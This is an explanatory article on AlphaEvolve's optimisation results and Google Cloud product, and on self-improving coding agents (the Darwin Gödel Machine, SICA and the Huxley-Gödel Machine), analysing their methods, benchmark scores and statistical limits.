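AlphaEvolve could change the tile sizes but not the calculation, so every candidate gave the same result apart from tiny rounding differences. For example, adding up 100 products in ten groups of ten gives the same total as adding them in five groups of twenty. The evaluator therefore only had to measure speed.

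The winning rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Google put it into production. According to the white paper, the search took days, while engineers had needed several months; according to the announcement, the earlier effort took weeks. People chose the kernel, the measure and the shapes, and the rules were checked by timing the kernel on TPUs.

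### The most this kernel could save

These two percentages give a rough idea of how much training time the kernel took up. If "23% faster" means that the kernel does 1.23 times as much work per second, its running time falls to 1/1.23, or 81.3%, of what it was. That saves 18.7% of the kernel's time. Let s be the kernel's share of total training time before the change:

s × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.01

s ≈ 0.053.

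The kernel took about 5.3% of training time, so no improvement to it could save more than that. By Amdahl's law, if a kernel that takes a share s of training time becomes k times as fast, the saving is s(1 − 1/k) of the original training time.

| Speed compared with the experts' rule | Training time saved |
|---|---|
| 1.23 times | 1.0% |
| 2 times | 2.7% |
| 10 times | 4.8% |
| infinitely fast | 5.3% |

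These figures are approximate. If "23%" means the running time fell by 23%, the kernel's share was 4.3%. The 1% is also rounded. If the true saving was between 0.5% and 1.5%, the share was between 2.7% and 8%.

A second 23% speedup of the same kernel would save only about 0.8% of the new, shorter training time, because the kernel now takes up a smaller share of it. Doubling training speed would require improving many other parts of the process. Even so, a 1% saving is valuable at this scale, since it shortens a 100-day training run by a day and applies to each later run that uses the kernel in the same way.

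### Assigning jobs to machines

The data-center result affects far more machines, though most of the benefit may not go to AI. Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns each incoming job to a computer. A computer that has run out of memory can't take another job even if most of its processor cores are idle. Engineers call those idle cores stranded.

The team gave AlphaEvolve the part of the scheduler that ranks available machines. They simplified the problem to two resources, processing power and memory. The search started from the rule already in use, and a simulator scored each candidate on past records of Google's jobs and machines.

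The rule that it found fits in a few lines. Let c be the fraction of a machine's free processing power that the job would use, and m the fraction of its free memory. The machine's score is

−(c + m + m/c + c/m).

The last two terms add up to at least 2, and equal 2 only when c and m are equal. The rule therefore favours machines on which the job would use up both resources in the same proportion. The other two terms favour machines with plenty of room.

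For example, suppose a job needs 2 cores and 8 GB of memory.

| Machine | Free cores | Free memory | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| Y | 20 | 10 GB | 0.1 | 0.8 | −9.0 |
| Z | 8 | 32 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.5 |

Machine Z has the highest score. Machine Y comes last because the job would leave it with 18 free cores but only 2 GB of memory, and few other jobs could use those cores.

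Novikov and colleagues tested the rule on recent records that the search had not used, then introduced it across all of Google's data centers. Measurements after the change agreed with the simulator and showed that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. This is the best supported of the four results because the rule passed a held-out test and its effect was then measured in real use. When Google announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, the rule had already been running for more than a year.

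The change was also low-risk. Borg filters out machines that cannot run a job before the rule ranks the rest, so a bad rule could waste capacity but could not send a job to an unsuitable machine. Google had considered using deep reinforcement learning to train a neural network to make these choices, but preferred AlphaEvolve's rule because it performed better and engineers could read it, predict its behaviour and fix it.

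### A circuit in Google's AI chips

In the third case, the team asked AlphaEvolve to reduce the size and power use of an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit without changing what the circuit did. Engineers had already optimized it heavily.

AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from the circuit by editing its description in Verilog, the standard language of chip designers. TPU designers confirmed that the new circuit was correct, and Google included the change in an upcoming generation of the chip.

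The practical gain was probably small. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that the software that later turns such descriptions into circuits found the same improvement, so the chip would probably have had it anyway. They do not report how much area or power it saved. The case is better evidence that AlphaEvolve can make a correct change to a mature chip design than that it improved the chip.

### FlashAttention

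Language models spend much of their time on attention, the operation that relates each word to other words in the text. FlashAttention is a widely used, efficient way to compute it. The team asked AlphaEvolve to reduce the running time of one version, which ran as part of a heavily used model on GPUs, the type of AI chip that Nvidia makes. The goal was to run a trained model faster, so this result does not affect training time.

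A compiler translates a kernel into chip instructions through a series of intermediate versions. Engineers rarely edit these versions and normally read them only to find faults. AlphaEvolve edited them directly, even though the compiler had already optimized them.

The FlashAttention kernel became 32% faster, and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs became 15% faster. The combined speedup is between 15% and 32%, depending on how much of the running time each took.

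Checking these edits was harder than checking tile sizes, because a bad edit could change the code's outputs. The evaluator compared each candidate's outputs with those of the original code on random inputs. This test can miss errors that occur only on rare inputs, so human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. Novikov and colleagues describe this version's benefits as potential and do not report that Google used it.

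The four cases divided the work between people and machines in similar ways.

| Case | Goal that the team set | Who or what checked the result | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini kernel | shorter running time | timings on TPUs, with half the shapes held out | 23% faster kernel, 1% less training time, in use |
| Job scheduling | less stranded capacity | simulator, held-out records, then measurements in all data centers | 0.7% of computing resources recovered, in use |
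| TPU circuit | less area and power, same function | verification methods and TPU designers | unnecessary bits removed, included in a coming chip |
| FlashAttention | shorter running time, same outputs | random tests, then human experts | 32% faster kernel, no reported use |

### The cache policies that took two days

In a May 2026 update on AlphaEvolve's first year, Novikov and colleagues reported that the system had gone from pilot tests to regular use in designing the next generation of TPUs. They quoted Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, describing one of its circuit designs as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went into the silicon. The update includes no measurement of what these designs saved. Separate papers describe methods and results that closely match two of the update's other claims.

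AlphaEvolve reportedly found better cache replacement policies in two days, where earlier work had taken people months. A cache is a small, fast memory inside a processor, and when it is full, the replacement policy decides what to remove. A common simple policy removes the data the program used least recently.

*ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to write new cache replacement policies for a simulated four-core processor. Each policy was scored by the number of instructions the processor completed per clock cycle on public recordings of 11 Google workloads. The search started from Mockingjay, the best existing policy on a standard set of benchmark programs. On Google's workloads, however, the processor ran 9.5% slower with Mockingjay than with the simple policy.

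After two days, the search had discarded Mockingjay's main components and arrived at something close to an older policy called SHiP. The new policy learns faster because it updates its predictions every time the program requests data, whereas SHiP gets feedback on whether a piece of data was worth keeping only when that data leaves the cache. The new policy ran 8.2% faster than the simple policy, compared with 2.9% for SHiP. The paper's headline gain of 5.3% is the difference between these figures.

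The two days cover only the search. Gupta and colleagues also prepared detailed prompts and starting code, and they had to inspect the resulting designs by hand because the simulator could not check whether they could be implemented in a chip. The gain was measured in simulation, since nobody had built the policy into a chip.

The slow evaluator also restricted the search. Some full simulations of a four-core processor took two to four days, so the search used much shorter ones of 20 million instructions. Gupta and colleagues then checked the winning policy on 75 million instructions from the same 11 workloads. The gain lasted over these longer runs, but the check doesn't show how the policy would do on other programs.

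Progress was slower on the standard benchmark programs, which experts had worked on for years. In 18 days, the search improved on Mockingjay by about one percentage point. Gupta and colleagues estimate that this was still three to five times as fast as people had developed earlier policies, based on how long the designers of those policies recalled taking.

### The 9% reduction in program size

The 2026 update also credits AlphaEvolve with ideas for compilers that cut the storage space of software by nearly 9%. *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) reports a matching figure of 8.79%. The search in that paper evolved a compiler's rule for inlining, which replaces a function call with a copy of the function's code. Inlining can make a program larger by creating extra copies, or smaller by giving the compiler more chances to remove unnecessary code.

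To test a candidate, the evaluator rebuilt the compiler with the new rule, used it to build a large Google search application, and measured the size of the result. Before applying the rule, the compiler checked that each inlining decision was legal, so a bad rule could make a program larger but not incorrect.

Chen and colleagues had the language model write the logic of a rule but leave its numerical settings open, and a standard tuning program then tried different numbers. With this division, the share of candidates that failed to work fell from more than 65% to 13%, and the search cut the program's size by more than 5% in about five hours.

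The final rule had 143 lines, compared with 2,115 in the handwritten version. It favours inlining functions that a program calls only once, because the compiler can then delete the original. Across more than ten other Google programs, the average reduction was 8.79%.

Much of that 9% was already available from Google's neural network for the same decisions, which achieved 8.52% on the same programs. AlphaEvolve's rule improved on this, the best existing method, by about a quarter of a percentage point. Its clearer advantage is that engineers can read it and add it to a compiler without building in a neural network.

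Making programs faster was harder than making them smaller. A search with Gemini 2.5 Pro started from a rule that never inlined anything and stalled at a rule 2.4% slower than the handwritten one. The newer Gemini 3 Pro started from the same point and also failed to beat the handwritten rule, even after about a week. It succeeded only when Chen and colleagues started it from the older model's best rule instead.

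### Klarna and other outside users

Klarna, a payments company, used AlphaEvolve on one of its largest transformer models, the type of neural network behind most language models. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) quotes a statement from Klarna's engineers, who reported that the search doubled training speed and improved the model's quality. The search tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks, or about one every five minutes.

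Klarna's doubling is far larger than Gemini's 1%, but it covers a whole training process, in which the search could make what the engineers called "deep architectural rewrites". The Gemini figure comes from changing one rule in one kernel, part of a system that specialists had already spent years optimizing. In its accounts, Google does not explain how efficient Klarna's process was beforehand or how Klarna measured speed and quality, so the result is hard to compare with others.

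The same problem affects several of the 2026 figures.

| Claim from 2025 or 2026 | Published method |
|---|---|
| Gemini kernel, job scheduling, TPU circuit and FlashAttention (2025) | described in the white paper, but the tests used Google's internal systems |
| Cache policies in two days | Gupta and colleagues, with public workloads and a public simulator |
| Programs nearly 9% smaller | Chen and colleagues, with internal Google programs |
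| Regular use in TPU design | none in Google's update |
| 20% less extra data written to storage by Spanner, Google's database | none in Google's update |
| Klarna's doubled training speed | a customer's statement, with no method in Google's accounts |

Only the cache result has both a published method and test materials that outsiders can obtain. The others require readers to trust Google or its customers to varying degrees. The scheduling and kernel results are more credible than most because Google describes the tests clearly and relies on the results in its own operations.

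Other customers have used AlphaEvolve on AI systems. Schrödinger, which makes software for chemistry research, reported a roughly fourfold speedup in training and running models that predict the forces between atoms. Pebble used it on a tool that recommends how to set up GPUs for running AI models and reported that the tool's prediction errors fell by 56%. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States connected AlphaEvolve to its Frontier supercomputer, which compiled, ran and checked new GPU kernels automatically. The laboratory called this a first step and gave no figure for the speedup.

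### AlphaEvolve as a product

Google began offering AlphaEvolve to selected customers in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*). It became generally available on July 9, 2026. Any Google Cloud customer can now run it on their own code, according to InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026).

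The division of labour is much the same as in the white paper. The customer supplies the starting program and the evaluator, which can run on the customer's own computers. Google's service sends new candidate programs to the evaluator, which sends back their scores. A director at the software company JetBrains told Google that engineers there "still own the benchmark, review, and release decision".

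According to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, one experiment can test up to 100,000 programs, 30 at a time, for up to seven days. Google recommends keeping the code below 4,000 to 5,000 lines, because the model writes worse changes for larger programs. It also advises against pass-or-fail scores, because if every failing program scores zero, the scores don't show which ones came close.

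Customers with several goals, such as speed and accuracy, can have the service draw some parents from the Pareto frontier. A program is on this frontier if no other program is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. A fast but less accurate program can then remain a parent alongside a slow, accurate one.

Google also teaches customers to use AlphaEvolve on language models. One tutorial in Google Cloud's *Use AlphaEvolve* shows how to evolve the settings for fine-tuning Gemma, Google's family of open models, to be better at calling software functions. Each candidate is a set of training settings, which the evaluator has to test by training the model with them.

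The model that writes the changes has improved quickly since the white paper. Experiments created before June 30, 2026 used Gemini 2.5 Flash unless the customer chose another model. Google changed the default to Gemini 3.5 Flash on that date, to Gemini 3.8 Flash on September 29 and to Gemini 4 Argon on October 26. An experiment keeps the model it started with, so customers have to start a new experiment to benefit from a newer Gemini model.

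## The Darwin Gödel Machine: a coding agent that edits its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is a coding agent that can edit its own code, like the Gödel machine, but it relies on tests instead of proofs. Zhang and colleagues, from the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI, introduced it in 2025 and revised their paper in March 2026. Unlike the DGM, AlphaEvolve rewrites programs that its users choose, and most of its own search code stays fixed.

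### How one agent produces the next

The archive begins with a single coding agent, which Zhang and colleagues kept simple so that any improvement would be easy to see. In the main experiment its base model is Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), which Anthropic released in October 2024. The agent has two tools. One runs commands in bash, a standard Linux command line. The other is an editor that can only show, create or overwrite whole files. To change one line of a 1,000-line file with this editor, the model has to write out all 1,000 lines.

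Each iteration produces one new agent in five steps:

1. Selection. The loop draws a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children.
2. Diagnosis. A second language model, OpenAI's o1, receives the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a feature request.
3. Editing. The parent carries out the request on its own code, as an ordinary programming task. The result is the child.
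4. Testing. The loop runs the child on a coding benchmark.
5. Storage. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent. The loop discards the rest.

The main text of the paper describes the parent as analysing its own logs, but according to the appendix, o1 analysed them in the experiments and decided what to change. The agent then worked out how to make the change. Zhang and colleagues chose o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available, and they see no fundamental obstacle to the agent doing the diagnosis itself. The instructions for o1 also included human advice, such as to build tools that work on any project and to avoid loops that might never end.

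For each failed task, o1 also received the tests that grade the answer, which are hidden from the agent while it solves tasks. This could have let answers leak into the agent's code, but Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of it.

The main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. Each new agent first attempted 10 tasks, which checked that it could edit code at all. If it passed, it attempted 50 more. If it then solved over 40% of the 60 and ranked among the top two in the archive, it attempted another 140. With this staged testing, the whole search cost about $22,000. Testing 80 agents on 200 tasks each would have cost around $93,000, since a test on 60 tasks cost about $350.

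### Choosing a parent

Let αᵢ be the share of tasks that agent i has solved, and nᵢ the number of its children that can edit code. Each agent gets a weight,

wᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(αᵢ − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + nᵢ),

and its chance of selection in each draw is its share of the total weight:

pᵢ = wᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼ.

The score factor rises from 0.05 for an agent that solves 20% of tasks to 0.27 at 40% and 0.5 at 50%. The other factor halves an agent's weight once it has one working child and cuts it to a fifth once it has four. Only an agent with a perfect score cannot be selected.

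Here is an invented archive of four agents:

| Agent | Tasks solved | Working children | Weight | Chance per draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 9 | 0.005 | 1% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 62% |
| C | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 23% |
| D | 30% | 1 | 0.060 | 14% |

C has the best score, but B is almost three times as likely to become a parent because it has no children yet. The loop could still select A, so the search can return to an early agent if later ones don't lead to improvements.

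### What the agent cannot change

The agent can rewrite its own prompts, tools and control logic, but it cannot change its base model, the archive's rules, the selection of parents or the tests. In the code that Zhang and colleagues released, the program that runs the search is in a separate file from the agent.

The DGM also cannot change its diagnosis step. *Hyperagents* (2026), a paper on a successor system, notes that people designed this step for coding benchmarks, which limits the DGM's ability to improve itself in other domains. The agent can therefore become better at carrying out feature requests, but the process that writes them stays the same.

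Zhang and colleagues kept the search rules fixed to save compute. They estimate that evolving the rules too could take exponentially more compute to reach the same improvements.

### Results after 80 iterations

The best agent solved 50.0% of its 200 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. It roughly matched OpenHands, a hand-built agent that solved 51.0% of the same tasks with the same base model. OpenHands was the best open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced.

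A separate run used Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages. Most of the exercises require the agent to write one file from scratch. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on 50 tasks, well above that of Aider, a popular hand-built agent. Zhang and colleagues then tested the first and best agents on the full benchmark, where they scored 14.2% and 30.7%. The gain shrank from 24.0 points to 16.5, which is expected when a search picks the highest of many noisy scores.

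They also ran three altered versions of the system to find out which parts mattered.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Fixed improver: the starting agent writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Greedy: the best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive: the newest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

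The version without an archive is a weak baseline because it must build on the newest working agent, even when that agent is much worse than its parent. The greedy version is a fairer baseline for testing open-ended exploration, which means building on many different agents instead of only the best one. Compared with the greedy version, exploration added about 10 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot.

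The SWE-bench run took about two weeks. It cost more than twice as much as the runs with a fixed improver or no archive, which cost about $10,000 each.

### The edits that led to the best agent

Six edits separate the best SWE-bench agent from the starting agent. The paper lists them in this order:

| Edit | Effect |
|---|---|
| Check the solution | reject an answer that is empty or changes only test files, and try again |
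| View part of a file | display a chosen range of lines |
| Replace part of a file | swap one exact passage for another, and refuse if the passage is missing or occurs more than once |
| Summarize | condense older messages when the conversation exceeds the model's limit |
| Produce several solutions | collect up to three, run the project's existing tests on each and have a model choose the best |
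| Use earlier attempts | show the model its previous solutions and their test results, and call on the judging model only to break ties |

Any experienced engineer would recognise these features, unlike the odd prompts that Promptbreeder found. The best Polyglot agent evolved similar features, with finer-grained editing and repeated attempts guided by test results.

How a change to the agent's code was implemented mattered as much as the idea behind it. Two agents in the SWE-bench archive, numbers 6 and 24, both came from requests for finer-grained editing. Agent 6 kept the old overwrite command, added options for editing lines or individual tokens, and scored 23.3%. Agent 24 replaced the command with the exact-passage tool in the table and scored 40.5%, and many later agents descended from it. The tool can't account for the whole difference, because agent 24 had already inherited the ability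 to view part of a file, which agent 6 lacked. Still, it would have been hard to tell from the two requests which would lead to the better agent.

Some of the improvement came from using more computation on each task, for example by writing three solutions and testing them all instead of writing just one. Zhang and colleagues confirm that the better agents cost more to run, although some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones.

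Two agents in the best agent's lineage, created at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, yet their descendants went on to beat every earlier agent. Sakana AI's summary of the work, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, credits some of these weaker ancestors with features that led to later breakthroughs.

Such dips may also be partly due to chance. For an agent that solves 20% of tasks, a score on 60 tasks has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so an agent can easily score below its parent without being any worse. The archive helps in both cases because it keeps agents that have a useful feature but a low score, as well as good agents that were unlucky in their tests.

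### Transfer to other models, benchmarks and languages

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the edits suited only one model by giving the starting agent and the best SWE-bench agent different base models.

| Base model | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), used in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |

The edits helped all three models, but by very different amounts, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained the most. With the starting agent's crude editor, it had done no better than its predecessor, so a poor scaffold can hide most of the benefit of a better model.

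Edits evolved on one benchmark also helped on the other. The best SWE-bench agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, close to the 30.7% scored by the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. The benefit in the other direction was small. The best Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. Polyglot tasks rarely involve changes to several files, so evolution on Polyglot selected less strongly for the skills that SWE-bench tests.

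Another run used mainly Python tasks from Polyglot. Its best agent did slightly better on Python than the agent from the six-language run, and somewhat worse on the other languages. It still clearly beat both the starting agent and Aider on languages the search had not used. These transfer results are good evidence that the edits are general improvements rather than tricks for passing particular tests.

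### What the fixed-improver baseline shows

The fixed-improver version keeps an archive and chooses parents in the same way, but the starting agent makes every edit. It gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 24. Most of the improvement therefore required no change to the improver. Letting the agents edit themselves added the remaining 11 and 10 points.

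With 200 tasks, the difference between 50% and 39% has a standard error of about 5 points, treating the two sets of results as independent. That covers only chance variation in a single test. A second search might have found different edits and reached a different score, and Zhang and colleagues report only one SWE-bench run of each version.

The Polyglot results are better evidence on this point. Three runs of the full system averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The fixed-improver version scored 28.0% in a single run, so the full system's advantage is probably real unless the fixed-improver version varies much more between runs. However, all of these scores come from the same 50 tasks.

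The 200 SWE-bench tasks also came from only three projects, with 153 from Django. Django supplies a smaller share of the full benchmark, 231 of 500 tasks, according to a count by the programmer Simon Willison. An edit that happened to suit Django would therefore have looked more useful than it was. These tasks don't seem to have been unusually easy, however, since OpenHands scored 51.0% on them and 53.0% on the full benchmark.

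The two versions ran for the same number of iterations, but the full system cost more. About 41 of its 80 new agents could edit code, compared with 26 for the fixed improver. Each working agent went on to more expensive tests, which accounts for part of the difference in cost. With an equal budget, the fixed improver could have run for perhaps twice as long, but that might not have helped much because its gains had tapered off early.

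The full system's extra points could come mostly from a single change, the switch to a better editor. The fixed improver had to make every edit with an editor that overwrites whole files, while the evolving agents soon acquired one that doesn't have this limitation. One could test this by fixing the improver at agent 24, which already had the better editor, and letting the search continue. If the full system still scored higher, the later edits would also be making the agents better at self-modification.

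### Whether better coding means better self-modification

The DGM selects agents by how well they solve coding tasks, in the hope that these agents will also be good at editing themselves. The search never measures this second skill directly. Sakana AI presents higher coding scores as proof that the system has become better at improving itself. The connection is plausible, because self-modification is a programming task and a better editor helps with any program.

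The strongest support is that 51.3% of children could still edit code when agents edited themselves, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made the edits. This suggests that the later agents broke their own code less often. However, a child that works is not necessarily better than its parent. The two searches also soon had different parents to edit, and some may have been easier to change than others.

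The Polyglot run gives a reason for doubt. Its agents used o3-mini to solve test tasks but Claude 3.5 Sonnet to edit themselves, so the rising score showed that the scaffold was helping o3-mini. When Zhang and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the full benchmark, it scored 33.3% in the final agent, hardly more than the 32.0% it scored in the starting agent.

So the evolved scaffold made the model that did the self-modification only slightly better at these coding tasks. Yet the self-modifying search beat the fixed improver by 10 points. Perhaps the new editing tools helped with changes to the agent's own code, which has several files, but not with exercises that mostly involve writing a single file. Or perhaps the gap had another cause, such as a lucky early edit. Either way, the rise from 14.0% to 38.0% did not measure how much better the agent had become at editing itself.

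Even if the two skills were perfectly linked, self-improvement would also depend on choosing what to change. Because o1 made that choice in both versions, the experiments don't test whether the agents became better at finding worthwhile changes.

### SICA, which builds on its best agent

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025), which appeared a month before the DGM, describes a similar system called SICA. It also keeps an archive of earlier agents, but always has the best one so far write the next version. That agent makes the edit and, unlike agents in the DGM, also decides what to improve by looking through the archive and its results.

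SICA judges agents by speed and cost as well as accuracy. For each problem, the agent receives a utility of

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, cost/$10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, time/300 s)).

If the agent reaches the 300-second limit, SICA stops it and halves the utility. The formula rewards speed so heavily that an agent that fails immediately at no cost gets 0.5, the same as one that solves the problem but uses nearly all its time and spends the full $10.

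The starting agent was more elaborate than the DGM's. It could hand parts of a task to other agents, and a separate model checked every 30 seconds whether it was stuck or had strayed from its task. Most of its parts used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with o3-mini for difficult reasoning. But like the DGM's starting agent, it could edit a file only by overwriting the whole file.

Robeyns and colleagues ran 15 iterations for about $7,000. They tested each agent on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, 50 programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench, and two sets of their own tasks, one on editing files and one on finding where code defines a given name. The table shows percentage scores at some iterations.

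| Iteration | SWE-bench | LiveCodeBench | Editing files | Finding definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 65 | 82 | 35 |
| 4 | 38 | 54 | 88 | 31 |
| 8 | 27 | 64 | 93 | 33 |
| 9 | 47 | 61 | 88 | 40 |
| 12 | 44 | 64 | 91 | 38 |
| 13 | 27 | 61 | 86 | 40 |
| 14 | 53 | 67 | 94 | 34 |
| 15 | 51 | 71 | 91 | 40 |

The main result is a rise in the SWE-bench score from 17% to 53%. The score varied widely along the way, going from 44% to 27% to 53% in consecutive iterations. With 50 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, so the exact peak is unreliable, but the upward trend is clear. The other scores improved much less.

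Part of SICA's SWE-bench gain came from the time limit. Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that the limit of five minutes per problem probably lowered the first agent's score, and that much of the early improvement came from faster file editing. SICA soon built tools for changing parts of files, as the DGM did. At iteration 9 it added a tool that finds definitions by analysing the structure of Python code.

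The greedy version of the DGM, which copies SICA's way of choosing parents, scored 10 points lower than the full DGM on SWE-bench. Robeyns and colleagues observed that early ideas in a SICA run strongly influenced later ones, which could explain the gap. A run that began with a poor idea, such as storing copies of open files, tended to produce variations on it. However, SICA itself reached a score similar to the full DGM's in 15 iterations at a third of the cost, although its starting agent, tasks and scoring were too different for a direct comparison.

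SICA gained little on tasks that depend mainly on reasoning. In a separate experiment with competition maths and graduate-level science questions, the starting agent averaged 76%, while o3-mini alone scores 87% on the maths and 79% on the science. The scaffold often just passed the question to o3-mini. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the reasoning aids SICA added interrupted a model already trained to reason.

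### Scaffold gains and model gains

The DGM's 30-point gain is large partly because its starting score was so low. *Raising the bar on SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that the same base model scored 49% in Anthropic's minimal scaffold, which had a prompt, a bash tool and an editing tool, and left as many decisions as possible to the model. Anthropic used the full benchmark and the DGM used a subset, but the DGM's final score is close enough to Anthropic's to suggest that the search mostly recovered what a well-made simple scaffold already provided.

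Newer models have gained far more without an elaborate scaffold. The SWE-bench team compares models in mini-SWE-agent, which gives them only bash and a simple loop. Vals AI's leaderboard *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) uses the same scaffold for most results but includes a few from commercial coding agents.

| Base model | Scaffold | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | DGM's starting agent | 20.0% (subset) |
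| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | DGM's best agent | 50.0% (subset) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | Anthropic's minimal scaffold | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 76.4% |
| GPT 5.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 82.6% |
| GPT 5.5 | Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | mini-SWE-agent | 88.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | mini-SWE-agent | 96.2% |
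| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | mini-SWE-agent | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | mini-SWE-agent | 97.0% |

The score in a minimal scaffold rose from 49% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% with Claude Opus 5. The new models came from training, which the DGM cannot do. Claude Opus 5 reached 97% without the DGM's special editor, three attempts or judging model.

The commercial agents scored lower than mini-SWE-agent with the same models, but they were cheaper and faster. Claude Opus 4.8 cost $0.67 and took about two minutes per task in Claude Code, compared with $1.92 and nine and a half minutes in mini-SWE-agent. A more elaborate scaffold may therefore be worthwhile even when it doesn't raise accuracy.

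Scaffold changes have also tended to add fewer points when the starting score was higher. The figures below come from the survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026). The last column gives each system's gain as a share of the tasks it previously failed.

| System | What it changes | SWE-bench Verified score | Points gained | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | its own code | 17.0% to 53.0% | 36.0 | 43% |
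| DGM | its own code | 20.0% to 50.0% | 30.0 | 38% |
| HarnessFix | the scaffold, using records of its runs | 45.3% to 57.3% | 12.0 | 22% |
| MemCoder | memory | 68.4% to 77.8% | 9.4 | 30% |
| Live-SWE-agent | tools, while it works | 70.6% to 75.4% | 4.8 | 16% |
| SWE-Pruner | the text that the model receives | 70.6% to 72.0% | 1.4 | 5% |

The fall in points gained exaggerates the decline, because a system that already solves 70% of tasks has at most 30 points left to gain. MemCoder removed almost as large a share of failures as the DGM. The methods and their goals also differ, so the table doesn't show how much of the decline comes from a better model and how much from a weaker search.

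SWE-bench Verified is no longer very useful for settling the matter. Vals AI stopped testing new models on it because scores had reached the top of the scale, and Epoch AI labels it flawed, with errors in an estimated 5–10% of tasks. Epoch AI also found that scores rose significantly when it upgraded its scaffold, test environment and token limits together in February 2026. Even a simple setup can therefore lower a model's score if it is badly made.

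A search over scaffolds can still add a lot when the tasks are hard enough for the model to fail. In the SWE-bench Pro experiment by Ren, Rong and colleagues, the DGM finished almost 27 points above the starting agent. This result supports Zhang and colleagues, who accept that better models need simpler scaffolds on current benchmarks but argue that a model can't fully replace external memory, advanced tools or parallel work. The gains from the search are harder to see on tasks that a newer model can solve with bash alone.

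## The Huxley-Gödel Machine and other ways of choosing which agent to modify

When choosing parents, the DGM favours high-scoring agents with few children, while SICA always builds on its best agent so far. Both rules assume that an agent that solves more tasks will have better descendants. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption and found only weak support for it. Some high-scoring agents had descendants that stagnated, and some mediocre agents started lines that kept improving.

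### How well a score predicts an agent's descendants

Wang and colleagues ran three searches to the end. For every agent in each search, they found the best score among its descendants, leaving out the agent itself, and correlated this with the number the search had used to choose parents. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would mean none.

| Search | Number used to choose parents | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | Polyglot |
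|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | the agent's own score | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| DGM | the agent's own score | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | the average score of the agent's whole line | 0.78 | 0.63 |

An agent's own score therefore accounted for only about 8% to 20% of the variation in its best descendant's score. These correlations give more weight to agents that were tested more. Without the weights, the line average still did better, but its lead over SICA on SWE-bench was smaller, with correlations of 0.51 and 0.44.

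To keep the comparison fair, Wang and colleagues removed an agent's own results and the branch containing its best descendant before calculating the line average. However, each row comes from a different search, so nobody has compared the two predictors on the same family of agents. Chance also lowers the correlations for agents' own scores, because a score on 60 tasks has a standard error of about 6 points, while a line average pools many more tests. The weak correlations may therefore partly reflect noisy scores rather than a real difference between coding skill and the ability to self-improve, though the score is a poor guide to which agent to modify in either case.

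### Clade metaproductivity

In biology, a clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants. Wang and colleagues define an agent's clade metaproductivity (CMP) as the score that the best member of its clade can be expected to reach by the end of the search:

CMP(a) = E[ max U(a′) ], taken over every a′ in the final clade of a,

where U is the share of tasks that an agent solves. Nobody can know this value while the search is still running, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) estimates it from the results so far:

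estimated CMP(a) = tests passed by the whole clade / tests taken by the whole clade.

In an invented family, agents A and B are children of the same starting agent, and each has two children of its own.

| Agent | Parent | Tests passed | Own score | Tests passed by clade | Estimated CMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | start | 12 of 20 | 60% | 27 of 60 | 45% |
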